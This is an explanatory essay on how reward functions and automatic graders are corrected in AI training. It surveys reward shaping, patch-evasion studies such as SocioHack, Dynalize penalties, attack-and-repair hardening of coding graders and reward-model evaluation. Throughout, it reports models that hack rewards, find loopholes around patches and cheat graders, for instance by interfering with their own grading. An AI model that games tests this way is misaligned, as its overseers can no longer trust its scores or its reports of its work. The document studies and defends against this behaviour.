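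A ceiling on an average also affects behaviour beyond the prompts that need correcting. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be harmless, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and constrained the average instead. Suppose half the prompts are medical questions, where the policy invents articles 60% of the time, and half are history questions, where it does so 1% of the time. A single multiplier of about 2.6β lowers the overall average to 5%. But the policy still invents articles in 10% of its medical answers, while the already low rate for history falls to 0.07%. Separate ceilings for medicine and history would avoid this, provided the designers knew to separate them.

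### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers sometimes add rewards to speed up learning, intending to leave the optimal policy unchanged. A theorem from 1999 identifies which additions do leave it unchanged and therefore can't correct a fault in it.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a road with four positions and a goal at the end. Each move along the road loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the designers add 3 points for every forward move between positions. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1 point, and the best policy is to ride back and forth forever. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for riding towards its goal and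 lost nothing for riding away rode in circles around its starting point.

The solution is to take the 3 points away when the bicycle goes back. The four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal gets 9. Each move then earns a bonus equal to the new position's potential minus the old one's. Going forward and back now loses 2 points, as it did originally. A direct ride to the goal scores 106 instead of 97, but the order of the routes stays the same because the potentials in between cancel out, so every other route to the goal from the same start also gains 9 points.

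Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this in general. An addition to the reward preserves the best policy if it has the form:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function that gives each situation a potential, s and s′ are the situations before and after a move, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards (it is 1 in the bicycle example). They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any addition that lacks this form may make a worse policy look best.

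Potential-based changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged, so a correction meant to change that policy must take another form. Suppose a coding agent sometimes breaks a working test and repairs it later. If the designers subtract 3 points for breaking a test and add 3 for repairing it, the two amounts cancel out. This correction is potential-based, so it gives the agent no reason to stop breaking tests that it will repair. Rewarding only the repairs would be worse, because the agent could earn points by breaking and repairing the same test repeatedly. Only a penalty that the agent can't earn back will discourage the breakage.

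Only a change to the reward that isn't potential-based can alter the best policy, but not every such change does. For example, giving a bicycle 1 point for each move forward and taking away 2 for each move back isn't potential-based, but the bicycle would still ride to the goal, because going forward and back would lose 1 point. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem on potential-based changes by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a particular task.

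Rafailov and colleagues give the corresponding result for a chatbot that receives one score per answer. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy, because the same factor appears in every answer's weight and in Z, and cancels. Subtracting 5 points from every reply to a request for malware therefore doesn't make the chatbot more likely to refuse. To do that, designers have to raise the refusal's score relative to the malware's. This result holds with the KL penalty in place. Ng and colleagues also allow multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, but under the KL penalty this can change the best policy, because it amounts to changing β.

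### What individual training steps do

The formula describes the best policy, but training moves a real policy towards it through many small updates and may never reach it. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, calculated how one update changes the next token's probabilities. The model assigns each possible token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. When training penalises a token that had probability p, its logit falls in proportion to p × (1 − p). Every other token's logit rises in proportion to p times that token's own probability, so the logits of the most probable alternatives rise the most.

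If we treat the three kinds of citation as single tokens, a large update might lower the logit of invented articles by 1.2, raise that of invented books by 0.3 and raise that of real articles by 0.9. Invented articles would then have a probability of 17%, invented books 13% and real articles 70%. A penalty in the ideal formula that reduced invented articles to the same 17% would give invented books 21% and real articles 62%. The update raises the logit of real articles more because they started out more common than invented books. If their starting probabilities had been swapped, invented books would have reached 70%.

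*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of one output mostly raises the probability of whichever output was already the most likely. The effect is stronger when the penalised output is rare. *SPS* (2026) derives the same effect for whole token sequences. Designers who keep penalising a failure after it has become rare may therefore make the policy more repetitive.

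Zhu and colleagues' experiments show that a local change in reward doesn't always spread to other behaviour. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems using only penalties for wrong answers. Its accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% achieved by a standard method that also rewarded right answers. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 96.9% of them, the same as before training. Training only on rewards for right answers reduced that figure to 91.2%, a sign that the answers had become less varied. One reason may be that the updates from penalties shrink as the penalised token becomes rarer, and stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

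These results are encouraging for penalties, but a maths checker penalises every wrong answer, including close variants of the same mistake, so the probability that wrong answers lose can only move to right ones. When a patch penalises only invented articles, the probability they lose can move to invented books. The method also relied on a model that could already solve most of the problems. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine what a model knows and don't teach it new behaviour.

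Training for reasoning reportedly often uses a tiny KL penalty or none. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Real training usually stops before reaching that point, so the proportions in the table indicate the direction of the change but don't forecast its size.

### Why changes spread between prompts

In practice, training a neural network on one prompt also changes its output on others, because it uses the same weights for all prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about over-refusal, uses a formula for how a training step on one prompt changes the model's output on another. One factor in the formula measures how similarly the two outputs depend on the model's weights. The more similar this dependence is, the more the change carries over, and if the outputs depend on completely different weights,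 the step has no effect on the other prompt.

Suppose a chatbot has a playful setting that users can switch on. Its tendency to use a certain joke is the sum of two weights, one that always applies and one that applies only in the playful setting. A training step that rewards the joke in the playful setting raises both weights by 0.5, because both contributed to the joke. The tendency rises by 1 in the playful setting and by 0.5 everywhere else, where the joke was never rewarded. A designer who saw that the reward applied only in the playful setting might wrongly conclude that its effects were limited to that setting too.

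### The goblins

Something very similar happened at OpenAI, whose models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

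Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explained some of this, but goblin mentions also grew from one model to the next, which suggested that training was involved too.

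OpenAI then audited the rewards by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had intended this reward only to encourage a playful style, but it also gave high scores to creature metaphors.

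That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. In the playful chatbot example, this would happen if nearly all of the relevant weight were shared between settings.

Reused data probably spread the habit further. Developers often train a model to imitate outputs from earlier models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A rewarded output that mentions a goblin can become one of the training examples, and the next model then begins with the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company didn't report an experiment that separates the effect of reused data from that of shared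 weights, so we don't know which mattered more.

### Why correcting the reward wasn't enough

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

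The exponential formula shows why removing a faulty reward can leave the habit in place. Suppose the original policy mentions goblins in 0.1% of its answers, and a faulty reward gives those answers a bonus of 3β. Training raises the share to about 2%. If the designers remove the bonus and train again from the original policy, the share returns to 0.1%. But if they continue from the trained policy and use it as the new reference for the KL penalty, the share stays at 2%, because the corrected reward doesn't penalise goblins and the KL penalty now keeps the policy close to its acquired habit. To get back to 0.1%, the designers would have to penalise goblins by 3β, which is a new direct edit with its own risks.

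The same applies if designers train a new model to imitate the old one's answers, because about 2% of the examples will contain goblins. So OpenAI had to filter its data as well as correct the reward. Wolf and colleagues' policies also had trouble recovering from a bad reward model. Before correcting a reward, designers therefore need to find out which policies and datasets it has already influenced.

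It was too late to do that for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the wording, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who prefer the original behaviour.

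## Whether training finds a way round each patch

OpenAI's instruction to Codex named goblins and pigeons but also covered other creatures. If it had banned only the named animals, the model could still have switched to hedgehogs. Patches to a reward are often too narrow in this way, because designers write them to block the failure they saw. In the earlier example of invented citations, probability moved from a penalised answer to a similar bad one that the policy already gave. Training also involves search, so it can find bad answers that the policy had almost never given before.

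### The nearest unblocked strategy

When designers penalize one behavior, a system may switch to a similar one that isn't penalized. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Suppose designers tell a system to make people happy, discover that it plans to give them heroin, and add a penalty for heroin. The system's best plan may now be to give people a similar drug, because the part of the reward that made heroin score well is unchanged.

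A larger penalty doesn't help. Say the heroin plan scores 10, the same plan with a similar drug scores 9.8, and a plan the designers would approve of scores 7. A penalty of 1 point on the heroin plan makes the system switch to the similar drug, and so does a penalty of 20. The system chooses the approved plan only when the designers have blocked every bad plan that scores above 7.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must be searching for high scores, which would lead it to a plan similar to the banned one for the same reason. Second, there must be too many options for the designers to list every one that resembles the banned plan. In noughts and crosses, they could check all nine squares and confirm that no other square works like the centre. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but chess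 programs don't need endless patches because the rules define checkmate exactly.

Training a chatbot against a reward model usually meets these conditions. The problem can also return after a patch has worked for a long time, because a more capable model can produce plans that its predecessor couldn't.

An early example is Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which designed fleets for a naval wargame in the early 1980s. Its fleets used the rules on fuel ships in an unexpected way, and the organisers changed those rules for the 1982 tournament. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole favoured ships that sank themselves when damaged so that they wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

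The argument's proponents also apply it to new feedback in the form of human-labelled examples. They argue that whether a way of pleasing people is unacceptable depends on so many things that no set of examples is likely to cover them all. Baldo and colleagues' results fit this prediction. They retrained a counselling reward model against known bad habits, and the next policy exploited it mostly through new bad habits. The proponents would prefer a system that chooses among approved kinds of plan to one that may do anything not yet banned. That would be difficult for a chatbot, which has to answer requests that nobody anticipated.

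### Learning the rule behind several patches

A system could instead work out the general rule behind its patches. Imagine a cleaning robot that rushes its work and breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. A better robot would work out what the patches have in common and stop breaking vases. Even the first patch requires some inference of this kind, since the robot has to recognise white vases in any room and any light.

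We can treat each patch as evidence about what the designers want, as inverse reward design treats a written reward. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that all vases matter and a 90% probability that only certain colours matter, with each colour having an even chance of mattering. Each time it breaks a vase of a new colour and the designers object, the second hypothesis loses half its weight relative to the first. The probability that all vases matter rises to 47% after three objections, 78% after five and 93% after seven.

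The calculation works only because the robot already had the right rule on its list. It is an open question whether patches about vases and other household accidents could teach a system something as different as not locking up small children. A system might also learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. Training gives an ordinary policy no incentive to do the calculation, because it rewards the policy for its score and not for guessing what its designers meant.

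Penalties can still generalise without deliberate inference, since a policy uses the same weights for many tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) penalised a model with 7 billion parameters whenever it exploited a loophole during training. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on two other sets of programming problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. But the penalties depended on knowing when the model had cheated, and designers who patch one observed failure don't have that information about failures they haven't seen.

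### Patching 72 simulated rule systems

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when patches accumulate. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in which a language model earns points for outcomes such as saving money on flights. Thirty-two are based on real regulations, without the amendments that closed known loopholes. The other 40 are invented and contain planted loopholes.

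In each round, the policy reads the regulations, the scoring rule and all the patches so far, then writes six plans. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out what each plan would lead to and how many points it would earn. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. The others get more reward the higher they rank in that round, and any that beats the best score so far gets a bonus. After each round, a language model writes a patch in plain English for every loophole that worked.

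After ten rounds on the real regulations, the policy had rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. The first successful plan for each regulation, written before any new patch, accounted for 44%, and plans written after patching began added the other 17 percentage points. An untrained copy of the model that saw its own growing list of patches went from 32% to 43%. Training therefore helped the policy get round patches, though by less than the 61% total suggests. An untrained model that wrote 60 plans with no patches found 54% of the loopholes. Some of these may have been described in its pretraining data, since all are publicly documented.

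Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring rule by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed how many the policy eventually found. This is partly because a penalty for having an account suspended, for example, doesn't affect a plan that avoids suspension. The use of ranks probably mattered too, because once a penalty has put a plan last in its round, increasing the penalty doesn't change the plan's rank.

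The usual restraints on training didn't do much better. On three of the regulations, the policy found 70% of the loopholes without a KL penalty and 67% to 73% with one, depending on the penalty's strength. Making the policy's sampling less random helped most, lowering the share of loopholes found to 57%.

The policy also got better at finding loopholes in general. After training on the real regulations, the best version found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes in the invented systems than policies trained on those systems directly. The policy had a long list of patches from which it might have learned what their designers objected to, as one might hope in the vase example, but its reward favoured plans that got round the patches.

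For five of the regulations, the researchers continued for 100 rounds.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

Loopholes accumulated throughout the runs. In the drug patent and credit card systems, later plans often reused the mechanism of earlier ones, reworded to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches addressed the visible way a plan earned points but not the underlying mechanism. The patches still helped somewhat, since every system reached its best score by round 50. In the last round, the pass rate was 17% for airline tickets and zero for the other four systems.

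SocioHack's design limits what we can learn from it about repairing a reward. A model wrote the patches, which were added on top of a scoring rule that never changed. If the rule rewarded an undesirable outcome, it continued to do so, and each patch only forbade one way of getting there. Designers who found such a fault would normally try to change what the rule rewards, which SocioHack didn't test. The policy could also read every patch, whereas a chatbot in training usually has to discover a penalty by trial and error.

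### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues also used overlays, but on a learned reward model, and with better results. In their method, called Dynalize, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers every five training steps, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one written penalty each time. A second, smaller model checks every answer against the current list and subtracts half a point for each penalty that applies. A penalty stays on the list until none of the sampled answers trigger it.

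They judged the policies on outside tests not used in training. With the reward model alone, the policy's counselling score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while its reward kept rising. With the added penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. In creative writing, the score fell from 58.9 to 56.0 without penalties and from 62.1 to 60.8 with them. The penalties therefore improved the policies and slowed their decline, but didn't stop it.

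Without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the "Okay" habit spread just as fast until a penalty explicitly covered it, so earlier penalties on other formulaic habits evidently hadn't taught the policy to avoid it. Dynalize needed 20 separate penalties for counselling over 200 steps, and the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end.

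Dynalize and SocioHack look more different than they are, partly because the researchers measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted loopholes, a number that can only go up. Baldo and colleagues measured answer quality, which can improve even if the policy keeps finding new tricks, as long as each one is caught before it spreads. Their reward model was also already a reasonable guide to quality, so a policy that lost its shortcuts could still earn reward by writing better replies. The penalties also helped with the retrained reward model, so designers can combine them with new feedback.

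### Attack and repair for automatic graders

Dynalize can respond to a bad habit only after it appears in training. Developers of coding tasks have started to look for failures in their graders beforehand. These graders are programs that test an AI agent's work, and agents can sometimes get full marks without doing the task. In an attack-and-repair loop, one model tries to cheat the grader, another repairs the grader, and the first attacks the repaired version.

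Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, show why one repair is rarely enough. They attacked and patched ten well-known tests of AI agents. The patches reduced the success of the original attacks to almost zero. But when the attacker tried again, the share of hackable tasks was less than half its original level on only four of the patched tests. On those four, up to three rounds of attack and repair cut the share from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. The others had deeper faults that patches to the code couldn't fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

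A repair has to let honest work through as well as block cheating, because a grader could block all cheating by rejecting everything. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) added a third model that attempts the task honestly after each repair. If that model fails, the loop discards the repair. They also let the attacking model read the grader's code, because it was weaker than the models the grader would eventually face.

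The researchers tried this on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. A stronger model that had taken no part in the repairs cheated successfully in 39% of attempts before the repairs and 17% after. When it was given publicly known tricks to copy, its rate of successful cheating fell only from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some repairs had left only one accepted way to solve the task.

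On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, the researchers saved time by checking each repair against a single reference solution instead of a new attempt by a model. The success rate of known tricks fell from 62% to 0%, and the rates for two stronger attackers without hints fell from 76% and 61% to 0%. But the final grader also rejected every honest solution in the test, because the repairs had blocked a standard programming tool that the reference solution didn't use. After a model relaxed two of the defences, more than 90% of honest solutions passed and the attacks still failed.

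In October 2026, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues improved on this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved each grader into a separate environment that the agent couldn't modify. Every repair then had to pass a review, accept all the honest solutions collected so far and let a model solve the task afresh. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions, but the fresh attempt showed that it would have rejected a new, equally good one.

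The table shows the results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, ran the loop, and three stronger models then attacked the graders. The figures are the percentages of attempts that succeeded before and after the repairs.

| Stronger model | Honest attempts | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.5 → 92.5 | 43.5 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 49.3 |
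| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 91.2 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7 → 79.1 | 23.2 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 40.2 |

The repairs barely reduced honest success here, and they held up well against stronger attackers who couldn't see the grader. Attackers who could read its code still succeeded about half the time. The results were weaker on SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, where 20% to 35% of attacks made without access to the grader's code still worked after the repairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell by eight percentage points.

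These figures come from models that the researchers told to cheat, which tests the patches harder than training in one way, since most policies in training have no instruction to look for loopholes. But policies in training make far more attempts, and training reinforces any loophole they find. Opus 5 still cheated successfully on 18 of the 102 repaired tasks within three attempts at each, without seeing the code. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

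At least one developer already uses such attacks to prepare for training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that attacked the model's training tasks and found many loopholes that the developers had not seen in training or covered in their clean-up. The developers continued until the agent could no longer cheat on any of the tasks. This shows that the tasks were secure against that agent, but a policy that improves during training may eventually become better than the agent at finding loopholes.

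### What makes a patch last

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, which shows what makes repairs last. All figures in this table are for Opus 5 on the same 102 tasks.

| Version of the grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without the code | Attacks with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment, no repairs | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
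| One repair after collecting up to 15 attacks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated repairs, attacker can't read the code | 93.8% | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| Repeated repairs, no separate environment | 91.2% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| Repeated repairs, no checks on honest work | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| Full method | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

A lasting patch removes the cause of a failure instead of one symptom. Many tricks on Terminal Bench depended on the agent being able to interfere with its own grading. Moving the grader to a separate environment removed that ability, which also blocked tricks of this kind that nobody had listed. When the researchers gave Opus 5 publicly known tricks, it succeeded in 5% of attempts against the full method and 82% against a version that had fifteen rounds of repairs but no separate environment.

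The patch also has to be tested against an attacker who knows about it. A single repair based on up to 15 attacks did much worse than repeated repairs, because all the attacks targeted the old grader and couldn't expose weaknesses that the repair left or created. The loop's attacker was more useful with access to the code for the same reason. It also helps to run the attacks rather than only ask a model whether a repair looks sound. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model judge accepted seven repairs, but running the code confirmed only one of them.

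However, repeated testing has diminishing returns. Without the code, Opus 5's success rate fell from 30% to 13% in the first five rounds, then only to 12% in the next ten. With the code, its success rate was still falling slowly when the loop ended, from 67% after ten rounds to 63% after fifteen.

Learned reward models are harder to protect in this way, because their faults are seldom as easy to isolate as an agent's access to its grader. A penalty on replies that begin with "Okay" leaves the underlying fault in place, which is presumably that the reward model scores one reply at a time and so can't detect that the policy uses the same opening everywhere. Baldo and colleagues tried to fix this by training the reward model on conversations of up to four replies, so that its input would include the repetition. The policy still exploited the reward model, in some of the same ways as before.

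It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a reward model has succeeded, since no program can check whether a counselling reply is good. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* proposes a second learned model, the auditor, for this purpose. The attacking policy earns:

reward model's score + λ log A

Here A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good, and a KL penalty keeps the attacker's answers plausible. With λ at 1, an answer with an A of 0.9 loses only 0.1 points, while one with an A of 0.01 loses 4.6. The attacker is therefore rewarded for answers that fool both models. But the auditor is a learned model too, so it may miss the same faults as the reward model.

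New feedback can also correct either a symptom or its cause. Pairs that mark down "Okay" at the start of a reply train the reward model to penalize that word, and the policy can switch to another opening. Judges who compare whole conversations and mark down formulaic ones address the wider problem, even if they can't say exactly what is wrong. As with a patch, their labels still need to be tested by training a new policy against the corrected reward and seeing what it exploits next.

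## How a change to a reward model is checked

Training a new policy is the most informative test of a correction, but it also takes the most compute, so it makes sense to check the reward model's scores first. Fein and colleagues reported results at several stages for one edit, removing length from AllenAI's reward model, which makes it a good example to follow. Because almost any result can otherwise pass for a success, anyone who proposes such an edit should write down beforehand which failure it should fix, by how much, and which scores it should leave unchanged.

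### Comparing old and new scores

The edit was meant to stop the reward model from marking down correct maths answers for being wordy. The model's accuracy on those answers rose by 19 percentage points, so the edit worked on its target. Measuring accuracy on the target answers can reveal an edit that is too weak, but not one that is too strong. In the earlier worked example, a length penalty twice the right size looked better than the right one on the pair that had prompted the edit.

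Counterfactual pairs can reveal an overcorrection if they include the opposite case, such as a concise right answer paired with a wrong one. AllenAI's model did about as well on those pairs after the edit as before. But the pairs cover only one kind of prompt, and on general prompts the edit strengthened the link between length and reward.

Reading the cases where the old and new reward models disagree also helps, since the edit changed the ranking only there. Fein and colleagues examined these cases for their hedging edit by having GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The answers that the edited models preferred expressed more uncertainty. This confirms that the edit worked as intended, but not that the new choices were better.

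Rankings can also stay the same while the scores move closer together. In AllenAI's model, the average gap between better and worse answers on general prompts shrank 11%, from 2.81 points to 2.49. The smaller gap has the same effect as a slightly stronger KL penalty.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

To check cases unrelated to the change, developers often use a public test such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table includes the paper's scores for AllenAI's model before any edit.

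| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do | AllenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot invented or wrong facts | 74.3 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Spot broken rules, such as "answer without the letter u" | 44.4 |
| Maths | 183 | Find the correct solution | 61.7 |
| Safety | 450 | Tell when to comply and when to refuse | 89.6 |
| Focus | 495 | Spot answers that drift off the question | 90.7 |
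| Ties | 102 | Treat equally good answers alike | 76.4 |

Unlike the other domains, Ties uses prompts with several right answers, such as a request for a colour of the rainbow, where "red" and "green" are both right. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This can expose an arbitrary preference among right answers that ordinary accuracy would miss.

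In Fein and colleagues' test, the length edit lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model from 79.8% to 77.9%, or roughly 35 more wrong choices. The edit may have damaged the model's judgement, or the model may have been choosing some right answers only because they had the favoured length. Someone has to read the newly wrong cases to find out which. Some labels may also be mistaken. For example, two language models had to agree on the factuality labels, whereas programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions.

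### How large a loss is acceptable

Fein and colleagues accepted an edit if it passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of five percentage points. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing changed, so a small sample can make a harmful edit look harmless. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the edit costs at least five points, and the data have to rule that out. Approximately, an edit passes if:

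measured loss + 1.645 × standard error < 5

With a standard error of one point, any measured loss below about 3.4 passes. All of the researchers' edits passed, including this one.

They chose a margin of five points because that was roughly the spread among the top five reward models on the public leaderboard, but this makes the margin generous. In Malik and colleagues' table, the best model scored 84.1 and the fifth best 79.5. A measured loss of 3.3 points would pass and move the best model down to second place. With enough test prompts, a loss of 4.9 points would also pass, and it would put the best model below the fifth.

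A model can also fail in a whole domain without its average falling much. Malik and colleagues give the six domains equal weight, while Fein and colleagues seem to have averaged over prompts, because their baseline is higher. If AllenAI's model fell to 25%, the level of guessing, at checking precise instructions, its average would drop by 3.2 points with domains weighted equally and by 1.7 with prompts weighted equally, and either drop could be within the margin. The margin is also a poor test for a weak model. DeBERTa passed after falling from 26.4% to 24.2%, which is about what guessing would give.

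Developers can fix most of this by setting a separate, smaller margin for each domain they care about. They should also compare every edit with the original model as well as the latest version. Otherwise, three successive edits that each lose three points could all pass, despite losing nine in total.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Accuracy tests need prompts with known right answers. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed comparing two rewards directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because potential-based additions and multiplication by a positive number change the scores but not the best policy. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes these differences first. It converts each reward R to a standard form:

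C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for a random action and destination from situation s, M is the average of m over all situations, and γ is the discount factor. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of moves:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

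Suppose a robot moves between its dock and a kitchen, and earns a point for each step it stays in the kitchen. The designers consider two versions of a bonus for going there. In the first, the same amount is deducted when the robot leaves, while in the second the robot keeps the bonus. The distances below are calculated with equal weight on all four moves and γ set to 1.

| Move | Original reward | Bonus paid back | Bonus kept |
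|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dock to kitchen | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Kitchen to dock | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from original without conversion | 0 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| EPIC distance from original | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

Without the conversion, both versions look very different from the original. EPIC correctly gives a distance of zero to the version in which the robot gives the bonus back, because the robot should still stay in the kitchen. If the robot keeps the bonus, going back and forth earns three points every two moves, while staying earns two points.

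The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on which moves are compared. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze, called Mirage, that matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. On moves made by an expert, who never went near that spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005, no more than the measurement error. On random moves it was 0.017, smaller than for two learned rewards that produced good policies. The fault showed up only on a mixture of expert and random moves, where the distance was 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage did much worse than one trained on the true reward, with an average return of −30.4 against −5.2. Designers who compare an old and a new reward only on the current policy's answers could miss a loophole in the same way.

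Later measures address other weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC scores learned rewards on moves unlike their training data, and introduces DARD, which takes account of which moves are possible. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove that their own family of measures limits the worst-case loss, measured relative to the best and worst possible results, and that EPIC doesn't. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure. But STARC is harder to estimate in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, although they were still the closest pair. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition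 Sparsity* (2025) deals with comparisons based on few sampled moves.

These measures are less useful for chatbots. Nobody has the true reward for a chatbot, so designers can only measure the distance between the old reward and the new one, which shows how much the reward changed but not whether it improved. EPIC also ignores the scale of the scores, so it would not detect an edit that halved every score, even though scale matters under a KL penalty.

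### Testing repairs to an automatic grader

Coding tasks allow a stricter check because they often come with a known correct solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026, third version November 2026) examines tasks in which an agent repairs a bug and earns a reward if the repaired code passes the tests. An exploit is a repair that passes the tests but behaves differently from the known correct one. A task is hackable if it has at least one exploit.

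The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of them and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%, so a hackability rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model searched for the exploits. Some of the repairs counted as exploits may be acceptable, since two good repairs can behave differently in cases nobody specified. Counting only cases that the bug report described, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%.

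The June version reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Three of its 14 "hackable" tasks turned out to accept only the correct repair, which the attacker had proposed as an exploit. When Sonnet 5.5 had no access to the correct repair, 31% of the supposed exploits that passed matched it.

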